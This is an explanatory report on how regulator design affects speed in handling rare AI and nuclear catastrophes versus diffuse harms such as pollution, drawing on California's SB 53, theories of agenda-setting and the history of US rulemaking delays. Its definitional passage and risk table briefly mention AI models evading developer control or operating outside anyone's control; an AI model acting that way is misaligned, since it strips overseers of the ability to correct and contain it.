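# Regulatory design and speed: frontier technology risks compared with diffuse harms

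## What are frontier risks and diffuse harms, and what makes a regulator fast or slow?

A regulator is a public body that writes rules for an industry, decides who may operate in it and penalises those who break the rules. Some governments put one regulator in charge of a whole technology, and others divide the work among several. Some regulators must approve a product before anyone may sell it, while others step in only after something has gone wrong. These choices affect how quickly and how well a regulator deals with a danger, and a design that suits rare catastrophes from new technology may not suit small harms that fall on millions of people.

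### Two kinds of harm

Frontier risk is the risk of rare but catastrophic harm from the newest and most powerful technology. In the 1970s the standard example was the nuclear reactor, which hardly ever fails badly but can contaminate a whole region when it does. Diffuse harm is harm that is small or hard to trace in each case but falls on many people. For example, smoke from coal-fired power stations causes a lot of illness across a country, even though no doctor can trace one patient's lung disease to one chimney.

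"Diffuse" describes how a harm is distributed, not its total size, and a diffuse harm can add up to more than a catastrophe. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the 1986 fire and meltdown at the Chernobyl reactor with coal-fired electricity. The Chernobyl accident killed roughly 35 people soon afterward, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000 among the five million or so people who received lower doses. Respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

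AI can cause both kinds of harm. A model might give a terrorist expert-level help with a biological weapon. A hiring program might mark down applicants from one group, each of whom misses out on one job and rarely learns why.

California's 2025 statute on advanced AI models, SB 53, covers the catastrophic end of this range. According to a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, the definition excludes a harm that kills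 thousands of people one at a time. Law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

### AI risks along the scale

Frontier risks and diffuse harms are the ends of a scale, and a harm can move along it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates a "decisive" route to catastrophe, in which one abrupt event does the damage, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions such as disinformation, surveillance and economic upheaval weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks already included a slow erosion of human potential or values. Kasirzadeh establishes that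 the accumulative route is possible, but not where its critical thresholds lie, so a regulator cannot yet use the argument to tell a tolerable accumulation from a dangerous one.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives two less speculative examples. The first is AI's effect on employment. By late 2025, national studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect on total employment, although other studies found falling employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. Some economists expect large falls in wages and employment if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all tasks. The second example is dependence on a few models. A hospital or bank that adopts a popular model adds almost nothing to the world's risk, but when thousands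 do, one flaw can cause failures in healthcare, finance and education at once.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories by how the harm arises: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Each category covers much of the scale.

| Category | Nearer the diffuse end | Nearer the frontier end |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, blackmail, fake intimate images | Major cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons |
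| Malfunctions | Invented facts, faulty code, misleading advice | AI systems operating outside anyone's control |
| Systemic risks | Fewer openings for junior workers, weaker critical thinking | Mass unemployment, simultaneous failures across sectors |

"Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread use across society. The EU's AI Act uses the same word for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, which is closer to frontier risk. The 2026 assessment also leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, because it has a narrower focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its three categories therefore don't cover all diffuse harms.

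### Four clocks

People who call a regulator slow may mean any of four delays: the time a legislature takes to pass a law, the time an agency takes to write rules under that law, the time it takes to decide a single case, and the time it takes to enforce. SB 53 shows how much these delays can differ in length.

The legislature acted quickly on SB 53. *CA SB53*, a page on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, shows that the bill was introduced on 7 January 2025 and signed on 29 September, a little under nine months later. Major legislation more often takes years, as Bengio and colleagues point out. But the process took longer if counted from SB 1047, a stricter bill that the same senator, Scott Wiener, carried through the 2024 session and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. To meet objections to SB 53 during its passage, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum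 penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The next step is rule-writing, which in the United States usually runs through notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule becomes binding. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year. Changing which developers the law covers now requires a new bill.

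The time to decide a single case is how long someone waits for a licence, a permit or a ruling on a complaint. Under SB 53, a developer can release a new model without waiting for permission, but must publish a transparency report at or before release. Under a licensing system like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, every model would have to wait for approval.

Enforcement runs from the breach or harm to the penalty or order. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they see an imminent threat of death or injury, and that fines can reach $1 million per violation. According to the committee's summary, the bill requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports, but the summary mentions no deadline for that review, so the state could learn of an incident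 within a day and still take a long time to penalise anyone.

A regulator's agility is mainly its ability to rewrite rules and reopen individual decisions quickly when facts change. A legislature can pass a law very quickly and still leave the regulator with very little agility.

### Design features that could change the speed

The OECD's *Best Practice Principles*, guidance from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, cover topics including a regulator's role, decision-making structure, funding and protection from undue influence. Six design features seem most likely to affect a regulator's speed.

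- Number of bodies. Centralisation is the degree to which authority over an issue lies with one body instead of several. A single body need not wait for others to agree, but if it stalls, nobody else can act. The OECD warns against multiplying institutions whose powers conflict.
- Prior approval or after-the-fact enforcement. Prior approval means that nobody may use or sell a product until a regulator allows it, so a slow regulator delays the product. After-the-fact enforcement means penalties, lawsuits or orders once harm or a breach has occurred, so a slow regulator delays the protection.
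- Breadth of mandate. A regulator with a broad remit can take up a new problem without a new law, but it has more problems competing for its attention.
- Discretion. A regulator free to interpret and update its rules can respond sooner, though wide discretion also invites disputes over whether it has exceeded its powers.
- Independence. Distance from ministers and industry protects a regulator from pressure to delay, and from capture, the bending of a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates; it also makes it harder for a government to order quick action.
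- Expertise and funding. Skilled staff can judge a new product without months of study, while a regulator that starts hiring only when a crisis arrives will be late.

After-the-fact enforcement is particularly weak against diffuse harm because it deters companies only if they expect to pay, and they will not expect to pay for harm that nobody can trace to them. Frontier risks can pose the same problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, without significant changes to liability law, courts would be unlikely to hold AI developers responsible for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because causation is so hard to attribute.

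*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, gives the clearest example of how discretion affects speed. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold by rule, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill. The comparison somewhat overstates the case, because a final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Winter and Bullock also concede that the fixed threshold probably reassured small companies that the law would not apply to them, and that people generally regard agencies as less accountable to voters than legislatures.

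Regulators' independence can vary in degree and by sector. In an OECD survey, 87% of energy regulators are independent, compared with 50% of air transport regulators. The OECD treats independence as a signal of commitment to goals that outlast political cycles, which is a claim about steadiness more than speed.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) and added that the gap is partly in what regulators examine. They traditionally looked at whether a product was safe and effective, but new technologies raise questions of privacy and autonomy that those tests don't cover.

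The mismatch is unusually wide for AI, where the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Lawmakers have often used the amount of computation that goes into training a model to estimate how dangerous it might be, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not measure.

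Bennett Moses, of the University of New South Wales, doubts that laws can be written so generally that no new technology will outdate them. The goal, in Bennett Moses's view, should be a legal system that keeps treating different technologies fairly and effectively as they evolve, which depends on institutions that can revise the law.

Even a regulator that kept perfect pace with technology would face a second difficulty, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980 in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" because businesses, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology. Faster lawmaking closes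 the pacing gap but does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because acting sooner means acting with less knowledge.

Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to deal with home taping, but according to Winter and Bullock, the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They contrast it with the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which they think has aged better. Two examples from writers who favour holding back do not settle whether regulators should wait, but the Act does show that an early rule can miss its target.

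Collingridge advised keeping mistakes correctable. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making a technology less sensitive to error. For example, a power system of many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few giant plants. Winter and Bullock apply similar thinking to government. They would hold off on heavy regulation of AI for now but spend freely on staff, testing and information-gathering, because a government that waits for certainty before hiring will be years behind.

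The dilemma is also less rigid than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology often does harm through a familiar mechanism. A new factory process, for example, may emit gases that chemists already understand, so regulators can act on existing knowledge. Reactors and airliners can fail in complex ways that are hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, so regulators can insist on layers of backup without understanding every path to disaster. The article places AI in a harder group, alongside synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Each of these names covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at the name can easily catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

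### Judging effectiveness apart from speed

A slow regulator can still succeed. Regulators began to control car emissions only after Americans had put millions of polluting cars on the road, but they then largely caught up. The estimated death toll from coal-fired electricity fell by 44% between 2004 and 2010 as controls tightened. Late control works only where the damage builds gradually and the environment can absorb the delay, so it does not work against a harm that is irreversible when it first appears.

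Success is also much easier to observe for some harms than for others. Researchers can estimate annual deaths from air pollution and see whether a rule reduced them. For a rare catastrophe, a low death count is weak evidence that a rule is working. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100 each year, the chance of forty years without one is about 67%. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, it is about 96%. Forty years without a disaster is therefore little help in distinguishing the two risks, though one is ten times the other. Aviation and nuclear regulators have somewhat better evidence because their industries also record small failures, which happen often enough to count.

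## Why do governments notice some harms sooner than others?

California passed SB 53 in under nine months, but only after somebody had persuaded its legislators that catastrophic AI risk deserved their time. For many harms, getting onto the agenda takes longer than passing a law. Some theories explain this by who has a reason to organise, and others by which events people notice and remember.

### Who has a reason to organise

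Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the best-known account of why victims often fail to organise. Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of a million residents $20 a year, and a filter would cost the factory $5 million. Together the residents lose $20 million a year, so the filter is well worth fitting. But a resident who spends a weekend lobbying for it gains only $20 a year, and gains the same $20 if somebody else does the work. Most residents therefore do nothing, while the factory's owner, with $5 million at stake, hires a lobbyist. Olson concluded that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones, even when the large group has more to lose in total.

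The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into a table with four cells, according to whether a few people or many would gain from a policy and whether a few or many would bear its burdens. He drew on short histories of the major federal regulators that Paul Quirk, a former student, recalls in The Regulatory Review writing for him in 1972. The examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a page on Stanford University's website.

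| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Clean-air rules belong under entrepreneurial politics because everyone gains a little and a few industries bear the cost. Strict rules for the most advanced AI models belong there too, since they would lower a risk to everyone at the expense of a handful of developers. In both cases the people who would benefit have not organised, so the rules need a political entrepreneur, meaning a politician, campaigner or journalist who takes up their cause. The table alone therefore cannot show whether a government will act sooner on diffuse harms or frontier risks.

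*A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* cautions that Wilson's table is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes. Quirk also notes that the table omits whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives, which may matter more in a polarised country than who bears the burden.

### Dread and availability

Political entrepreneurs can draw attention to some harms more easily than others. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that ordinary people's sense of risk does not closely follow expected deaths. People are especially afraid of dangers they cannot control, did not choose and can imagine killing many at once. Slovic called this quality dread, and it helps explain why a nuclear reactor can frighten people more than a coal-fired power station that does more damage.

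American support for building more nuclear plants fell sharply after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a partial reactor meltdown that killed nobody. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) reports that 57% of Americans favoured building more plants in the month before the accident and 46% a month after it. Opposition rose from 30% to 45%. Dread may not explain the whole change, because a partial meltdown is also evidence about how reliable reactors are.

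Alarm can also reinforce itself, a process that *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Suppose a few residents blame a landfill for their illnesses. A neighbour who knows no chemistry takes their worry as evidence and repeats it. Another neighbour has doubts but keeps quiet, for fear of seeming indifferent to sick children. Everyone else hears the worry but not the doubts, so the danger seems better established than it is.

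Kuran and Sunstein accept that activists who try to start cascades sometimes do good. But a cascade can form around a trivial risk as well as a serious one, so they would further insulate civil servants from mass demands for new rules and give the public an accessible scientific database. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that attitudes to risk partly express people's cultural values. They want procedures that keep regulation both rational and responsive to the public. The two sides disagree about how far governments should follow public alarm, but neither needs to assume that alarm rises in proportion to deaths.

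### Disasters and closed agendas

True, Jones and Baumgartner (2006), in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, observe that most areas of policy are stable most of the time but occasionally change a great deal at once. In stable periods, a small circle of officials and interest groups who agree about the nature of a problem can run policy with little outside attention. Large changes become possible when people outside the circle start to see the problem differently and join the argument. Baumgartner and Jones studied American nuclear power as one of their main cases.

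A disaster can bring outsiders into a policy debate. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, all examples of what political scientists call focusing events. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already highly polarised.

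After Three Mile Island, most members of the House of Representatives supported more inspection and reporting but would not stop nuclear plants from being built or opened. In the votes Kahn lists, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend another $5 million on training nuclear inspectors, and 217 to 161 to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report which reactors met particular safety rules. It voted 254 to 135 against a six-month moratorium on new construction permits, and 235 to 147 against blocking operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan.

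Interest groups also compete to define what a disaster was about. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) explains that some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. An oil company, for example, would rather discuss one captain's mistake than the design of every tanker. They do not have long to argue, because news coverage of the kinds of disaster Kahn examined fell back to its usual level within a couple of years. An agency that takes longer than that to write a rule will finish it after much of the public has stopped paying attention.

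### Catastrophes that have never happened

A catastrophe that has never happened has no victims to testify and no footage for campaigners to show. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that societies neglect such risks for this reason. (Wiener is a Duke University scholar, not the senator behind SB 53.) The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using it. A fishing town can see its catch shrink and learn to set limits, but societies can't learn this way from a catastrophe that comes once in centuries, if at all.

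Wiener identifies three causes of neglect. The first is unavailability, which means that people underrate a danger when no example comes to mind. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, also say that availability can lead people to either excessive precaution or neglect. The second is mass numbing, in which concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. The third is underdeterrence, in which the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company because the damage would far exceed what it could pay. The public often worries more than experts do about risks that people have lived through, but Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes.

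Governments can have much more experience of one harm than another, even when both cause the same number of expected deaths. Suppose a pollutant kills 500 people every year, while a new technology has a 1-in-200 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000. The accident also averages 500 deaths a year (100,000 ÷ 200), so a seven-year delay in regulating either one would lead to 3,500 expected deaths.

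Politicians would experience the two seven-year delays very differently. The pollutant would kill 3,500 people, and each year's deaths would strengthen the case for acting. The technology has a 0.5% chance of an accident each year. Seven years would pass without one 96.6% of the time, making the delay seem harmless, but there is a 3.4% chance that at least 100,000 people would die. The chance of avoiding an accident for ten years is still 95%, and an accident doesn't become more likely than not until year 139.

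Ten years of records would also give the wrong idea of the technology's danger, because they would show an average of either zero deaths a year or at least 10,000, and never anything close to 500. People who judge by experience will probably ignore the technology, but if an accident happens early, they may greatly overestimate the chance of another.

Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that a remedy works. If new rules halved both dangers, officials would soon see deaths from the pollutant fall to 250 a year, but the technology's chance of a decade without a disaster would rise only from 95% to 97.5%. Wiener argues that this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, is the best reason for taking precautions, though careless precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

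The pollutant in the example is easier to notice than many real ones. If the 500 victims die of common lung and heart diseases, their deaths are hidden in a much larger total, and governments can learn from them only if researchers measure people's exposure to the pollutant and estimate its effects.

The example also leaves out irreversibility, so the two delays can be equal in expected deaths without being equally bad. A government that acts seven years late on the pollutant can still prevent the deaths that would have followed. It may not have that chance with the technology if an accident makes a region uninhabitable or destroys the institutions that would have responded, which is a reason to act sooner on the technology.

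The 1-in-200 figure is the most questionable part of the example. If there have been no accidents, it has to come from models and expert judgement. Suppose half the experts put the annual chance at 1 in 100 and the other half at 1 in 10,000. The average is still about 1 in 200, but the pessimists expect 1,000 deaths a year and the optimists expect 10. A decade without an accident should shift opinion only slightly. Someone who first gave the pessimists a 50% chance of being right should then give them 47.5%. Uncertainty therefore matters more in practice than Wiener's argument suggests, because it gives opponents of regulation a respectable reason to wait, and waiting does not resolve it.

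### Evidence from votes and policies

American gun policy can be used to test whether vivid deaths count for more than ordinary ones, because guns cause both. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) used 20,409 gun bills from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014 to compare states before and after a mass shooting with other states over the same years. Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of gun deaths, yet each one raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. They estimate that about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides would prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. That figure is imprecise, and the victims differ in more than the publicity they receive, but the gap is large enough to favour the availability theory over any theory in which legislators respond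 to the number of deaths.

The laws that legislatures then enacted were not always stricter. Luca and colleagues found that the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting where Republicans controlled the legislature. They found no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions, although those estimates were also imprecise, partly because the people they hired to classify the laws often disagreed. A shooting put guns on the agenda, and the party in power then passed the remedy it already preferred. This supports Quirk's complaint that Wilson's table leaves out ideology.

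Individual legislators seem to change their positions on guns very little after a mass shooting in their district. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to estimate the positions of 14,585 state legislators. They then looked for shifts after 53 mass shootings, which affected the districts of 90 legislators. The average effect was close to zero, and the data rule out any shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. One Republican told them that party leaders had threatened to make speaking about gun control very expensive, but they could not confirm this. Because the study compares districts, it would not detect a shooting's effect if legislators everywhere shifted together.

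Kahn's study of Congress seems at first to contradict Birkland. Kahn compared representatives' votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002 with their votes on 15 measures that followed five disasters: Love Canal (a toxic landfill in New York State), Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. On average, representatives were less likely to take the pro-environment side on the post-disaster measures. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to move towards the pro-environment side.

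But the votes were on different bills. A disaster may encourage sponsors to propose stricter measures, which lose some votes and still make the law tougher. Kahn did not model how many bills members proposed or in what order. The 15 measures also exclude the lopsided vote for more inspector training, because the campaign group whose records Kahn used had not listed it as a key vote. After Love Canal, Congress did create the $1.6 billion Superfund to clean up toxic waste. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that disasters convert opponents, but much weaker evidence against Birkland's claim that disasters can lead to action on a stalled issue.

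International evidence gives Birkland less support. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 10,976 natural hazard events and 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 disaster-preparedness activities from 1 to 5. Countries that suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters between 2007 and 2011 did not report greater improvement over the next four years, and if anything reported slightly less. Sixty-three of the 85 countries reported improvement overall, so governments were changing policy for other reasons. However, self-ratings are a weak measure, and a national average could hide an important reform after a single flood.

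*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing Wiener's theory. The researchers matched 673 disasters with 3,604 steps that cities had taken to adapt. Some 47% of the steps dealt with a type of disaster that had already struck the region, and only 17% dealt with a type that had not. Cities in regions with more frequent disasters took fewer steps against unfamiliar types, even after the researchers allowed for city size and political stability. The number of deaths had little effect. The pattern suggests that experience can lead cities to prepare for familiar disasters at the expense of unfamiliar ones, as Wiener would expect. However, a heatwave in a city that usually floods is much less unfamiliar than a catastrophe that nobody has ever seen.

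SB 53 is a counterexample to the strongest version of Wiener's theory. California legislated against AI catastrophes before one had happened, prompted by expert warnings and a persistent sponsor. This approach depends on someone in government listening to experts when the public is focused on other things. A regulator with its own specialists and a standing duty to look for new dangers can do this routinely, and could also commission the studies that make a diffuse harm visible.

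## How long does it take to make a rule, and where does the time go?

After a US agency decides to address a harm, it can take from a few months to nearly two decades to write a binding rule that courts will uphold. Much of that time can pass before the public sees a draft.

### From evidence to a binding rule

An agency can make rules only on subjects that Congress has assigned to it. It must also gather evidence first, so that the rule isn't based on guesswork. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to restrict a solvent, its staff must work out how much of it people breathe in, what it does to them and what a restriction would cost.

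The agency then writes a draft, called a notice of proposed rulemaking. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make rules, requires the draft to include little more than the legal authority and the substance of the proposal, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Judges require much more. According to Pierce's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), they reject drafts that do not foreshadow the final rule or identify the studies behind it, and the draft of a major rule can run to hundreds of pages. These requirements let outsiders check the agency's evidence while the rule can still change, but they also push the agency to settle almost everything before it publishes the draft.

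The White House reviews important rules as drafts and again before they become final. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks that they fit the president's priorities and do not conflict with another agency's plans. Rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year also need an estimate of costs and benefits. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, warned that this screening could unduly slow all rulemaking (ACUS 1993). But one review typically takes about two and a half months, according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and the total time a rule took. Two reviews of ordinary length cannot explain why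 a rule takes seven years, although preparing for them may add more time than the reviews themselves.

Notice and comment gives the people affected a say, and sometimes gives the agency information it lacked. The agency must answer every comment that raises a material point, so it first has to find those comments among all the others. The Fish and Wildlife Service received more than 600,000 comments on its proposal to protect the polar bear, and only a small percentage were substantive. Agencies also explain their rules at much greater length than they used to. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found that the National Park Service's final rules averaged 849 words before 1976 and 4,014 words afterwards. One rule from 1959 said only that officials had considered all relevant matters. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in a single Washington park devoted nearly 6,000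 words to the comments alone.

A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major rule, which gives Congress time to consider rejecting it. Opponents can also sue. Judges strike down rules that exceed the agency's powers or that they find "arbitrary and capricious", and they examine the agency's reasoning in detail under what lawyers call hard look review. This protects people from officials who overreach, but it has become less predictable for agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended a 40-year practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer (Revesz, 2025, *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*). An agency that applies an old statute to a new technology can now be less sure that courts will accept its reading.

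### What the measurements cover

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, took from 15 months to 19 years to develop and issue a standard. OSHA's process was about 50% longer than EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012).

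Experts and officials blamed the delays on added procedures, strict court review and changing priorities. When OSHA concentrated on one standard, others that had been priorities had to wait. But the auditors could not account for all the time. In Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, one of them says that nobody had documented why the scaffold rule took 19 years. Several experts thought that past defeats in court had led OSHA to try to make its standards invulnerable to legal challenge. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA officials denied this, saying they expect a lawsuit whatever they write.

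Figures for other agencies look very different, partly because researchers measure from different starting points. The table's second row comes from a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The third comes from a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues that Pierce cites, and the last from Yackee and Yackee.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Time to the final rule |
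|---|---|---|
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Start of development | Over 7 years on average |
| Economically significant rules, all agencies | First listing in the regulatory agenda | About 2.5 years on average, and almost 4 at EPA |
| 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution | Start of work before the draft | About 5.5 years on average |
| Interior Department rules, 1976–1990 | Publication of the draft | 65% within a year, 90% within about two |

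In the study of air pollution rules, EPA spent an average of four years preparing the draft and another year and a half getting from the draft to the final rule. Nearly three-quarters of the time passed before the public could formally comment. EPA also kept changing many of the rules for years after issuing them, in response to lawsuits and petitions.

Political pressure can shorten the process. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses data from 1997 to 2014, finds that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, and faster still when a statute set a deadline. A deadline for one rule can also delay other rules.

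### Has rulemaking ossified?

Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made "ossification" a standard term for the slowing of American rulemaking. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) argued that added procedures, analyses and outside reviews were pushing agencies towards methods that gave the public less say. Companies with money at stake hire consultants to attack every detail of a proposal, and the agency has to answer every criticism because a court might send back the whole rule over one it missed. A slow process also reduces agility, because after years of this work officials are reluctant to reopen the rule when facts change.

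*Justice Denied* (McGarity, 2013), testimony to a Senate committee, uses OSHA as its main example. The agency issued health standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene and other substances in its early years, but none of any consequence under George W. Bush. In 2013 it proposed a limit on silica dust that it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year. If that estimate is right, each year of delay results in about that many preventable deaths.

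Yackee and Yackee, a law professor and a public affairs scholar at the University of Wisconsin, tested the ossification thesis on 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years before 1976 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules in the later period, abandoned more drafts, taken longer and relied more on informal announcements.

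Only the prediction about time was correct. The department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of the draft in the earlier period, and about 40% in the later one. But its annual output rose by more than half, it completed 88% of its drafts compared with 89% before, and informal announcements did not generally increase. Only 17 rules in the dataset took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was weak, and that some of the extra time had probably produced better explanations.

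Pierce replied that they had measured time only from the draft, which leaves out the years of preparation before it. He also objected that their dataset mixes a few bitterly disputed rules with many routine ones, whereas ossification mainly affects the hundred or so economically significant rules that agencies issue each year. McGarity likewise concedes that the process works reasonably well for minor rules, and even for many major ones, but not when companies will spend heavily to fight a rule.

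Yackee and Yackee's own results give this objection some support. After 1973 the Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide which species to protect under the Endangered Species Act, and these decisions often involved difficult science and angry landowners or developers. It finished slightly under 60% of those rules within a year of the draft, compared with virtually all its other rules. But in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedures might even speed rules up at first, and that economically significant rules were no more likely than others to be delayed.

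Pierce goes too far in suggesting that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years. That figure comes from applying the ratio from EPA's air pollution rules to a two-year Interior rule. But most Interior rules took under a year from the draft, many dealt with much simpler matters, and nobody knows how long the department spent preparing them.

The Interior data also omit rules that officials wanted but never proposed because they expected to lose in court, and they don't show how many rules the country needed. McGarity told Yackee and Yackee that the right comparison is with how well rulemaking should work, which a count of past rules cannot determine. The evidence supports a narrower version of the thesis, that routine rules move fairly quickly and some contested ones take many years. It is unclear how much of that delay the courts cause, because most studies of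 contested rules look at only one or a few cases.

Rules whose costs fall on a few companies, such as clean-air rules and strict rules for the most advanced AI models, are likely to be contested.

### Asbestos, from 1989 to 2026

Asbestos is a mineral that resists fire and heat, but breathing its fibres can cause cancer and other lung disease. In 1989 EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule because EPA had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" approach (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). The statute required EPA to show that no less restrictive measure would give enough protection, which is hard to prove for every product containing asbestos.

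Congress removed that requirement in 2016. EPA completed a new risk evaluation in December 2020. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the country, with later deadlines for some uses.

The two bans came 35 years apart, and 25 of those years passed between the court's decision and the new statute. This history fits McGarity's complaint about courts well. But a shorter comment period would have made almost no difference, because the longest delay was the wait for Congress to change the law.

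Industry groups then challenged the 2024 ban in court as too strict, while unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban and would need at least 30 months to finish. It blamed deadlines for other rules, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reports that EPA dropped the plan three weeks later.

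On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had proved standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. The asbestos ban therefore remains in force, but National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that the judges did not decide whether EPA had exceeded its powers.

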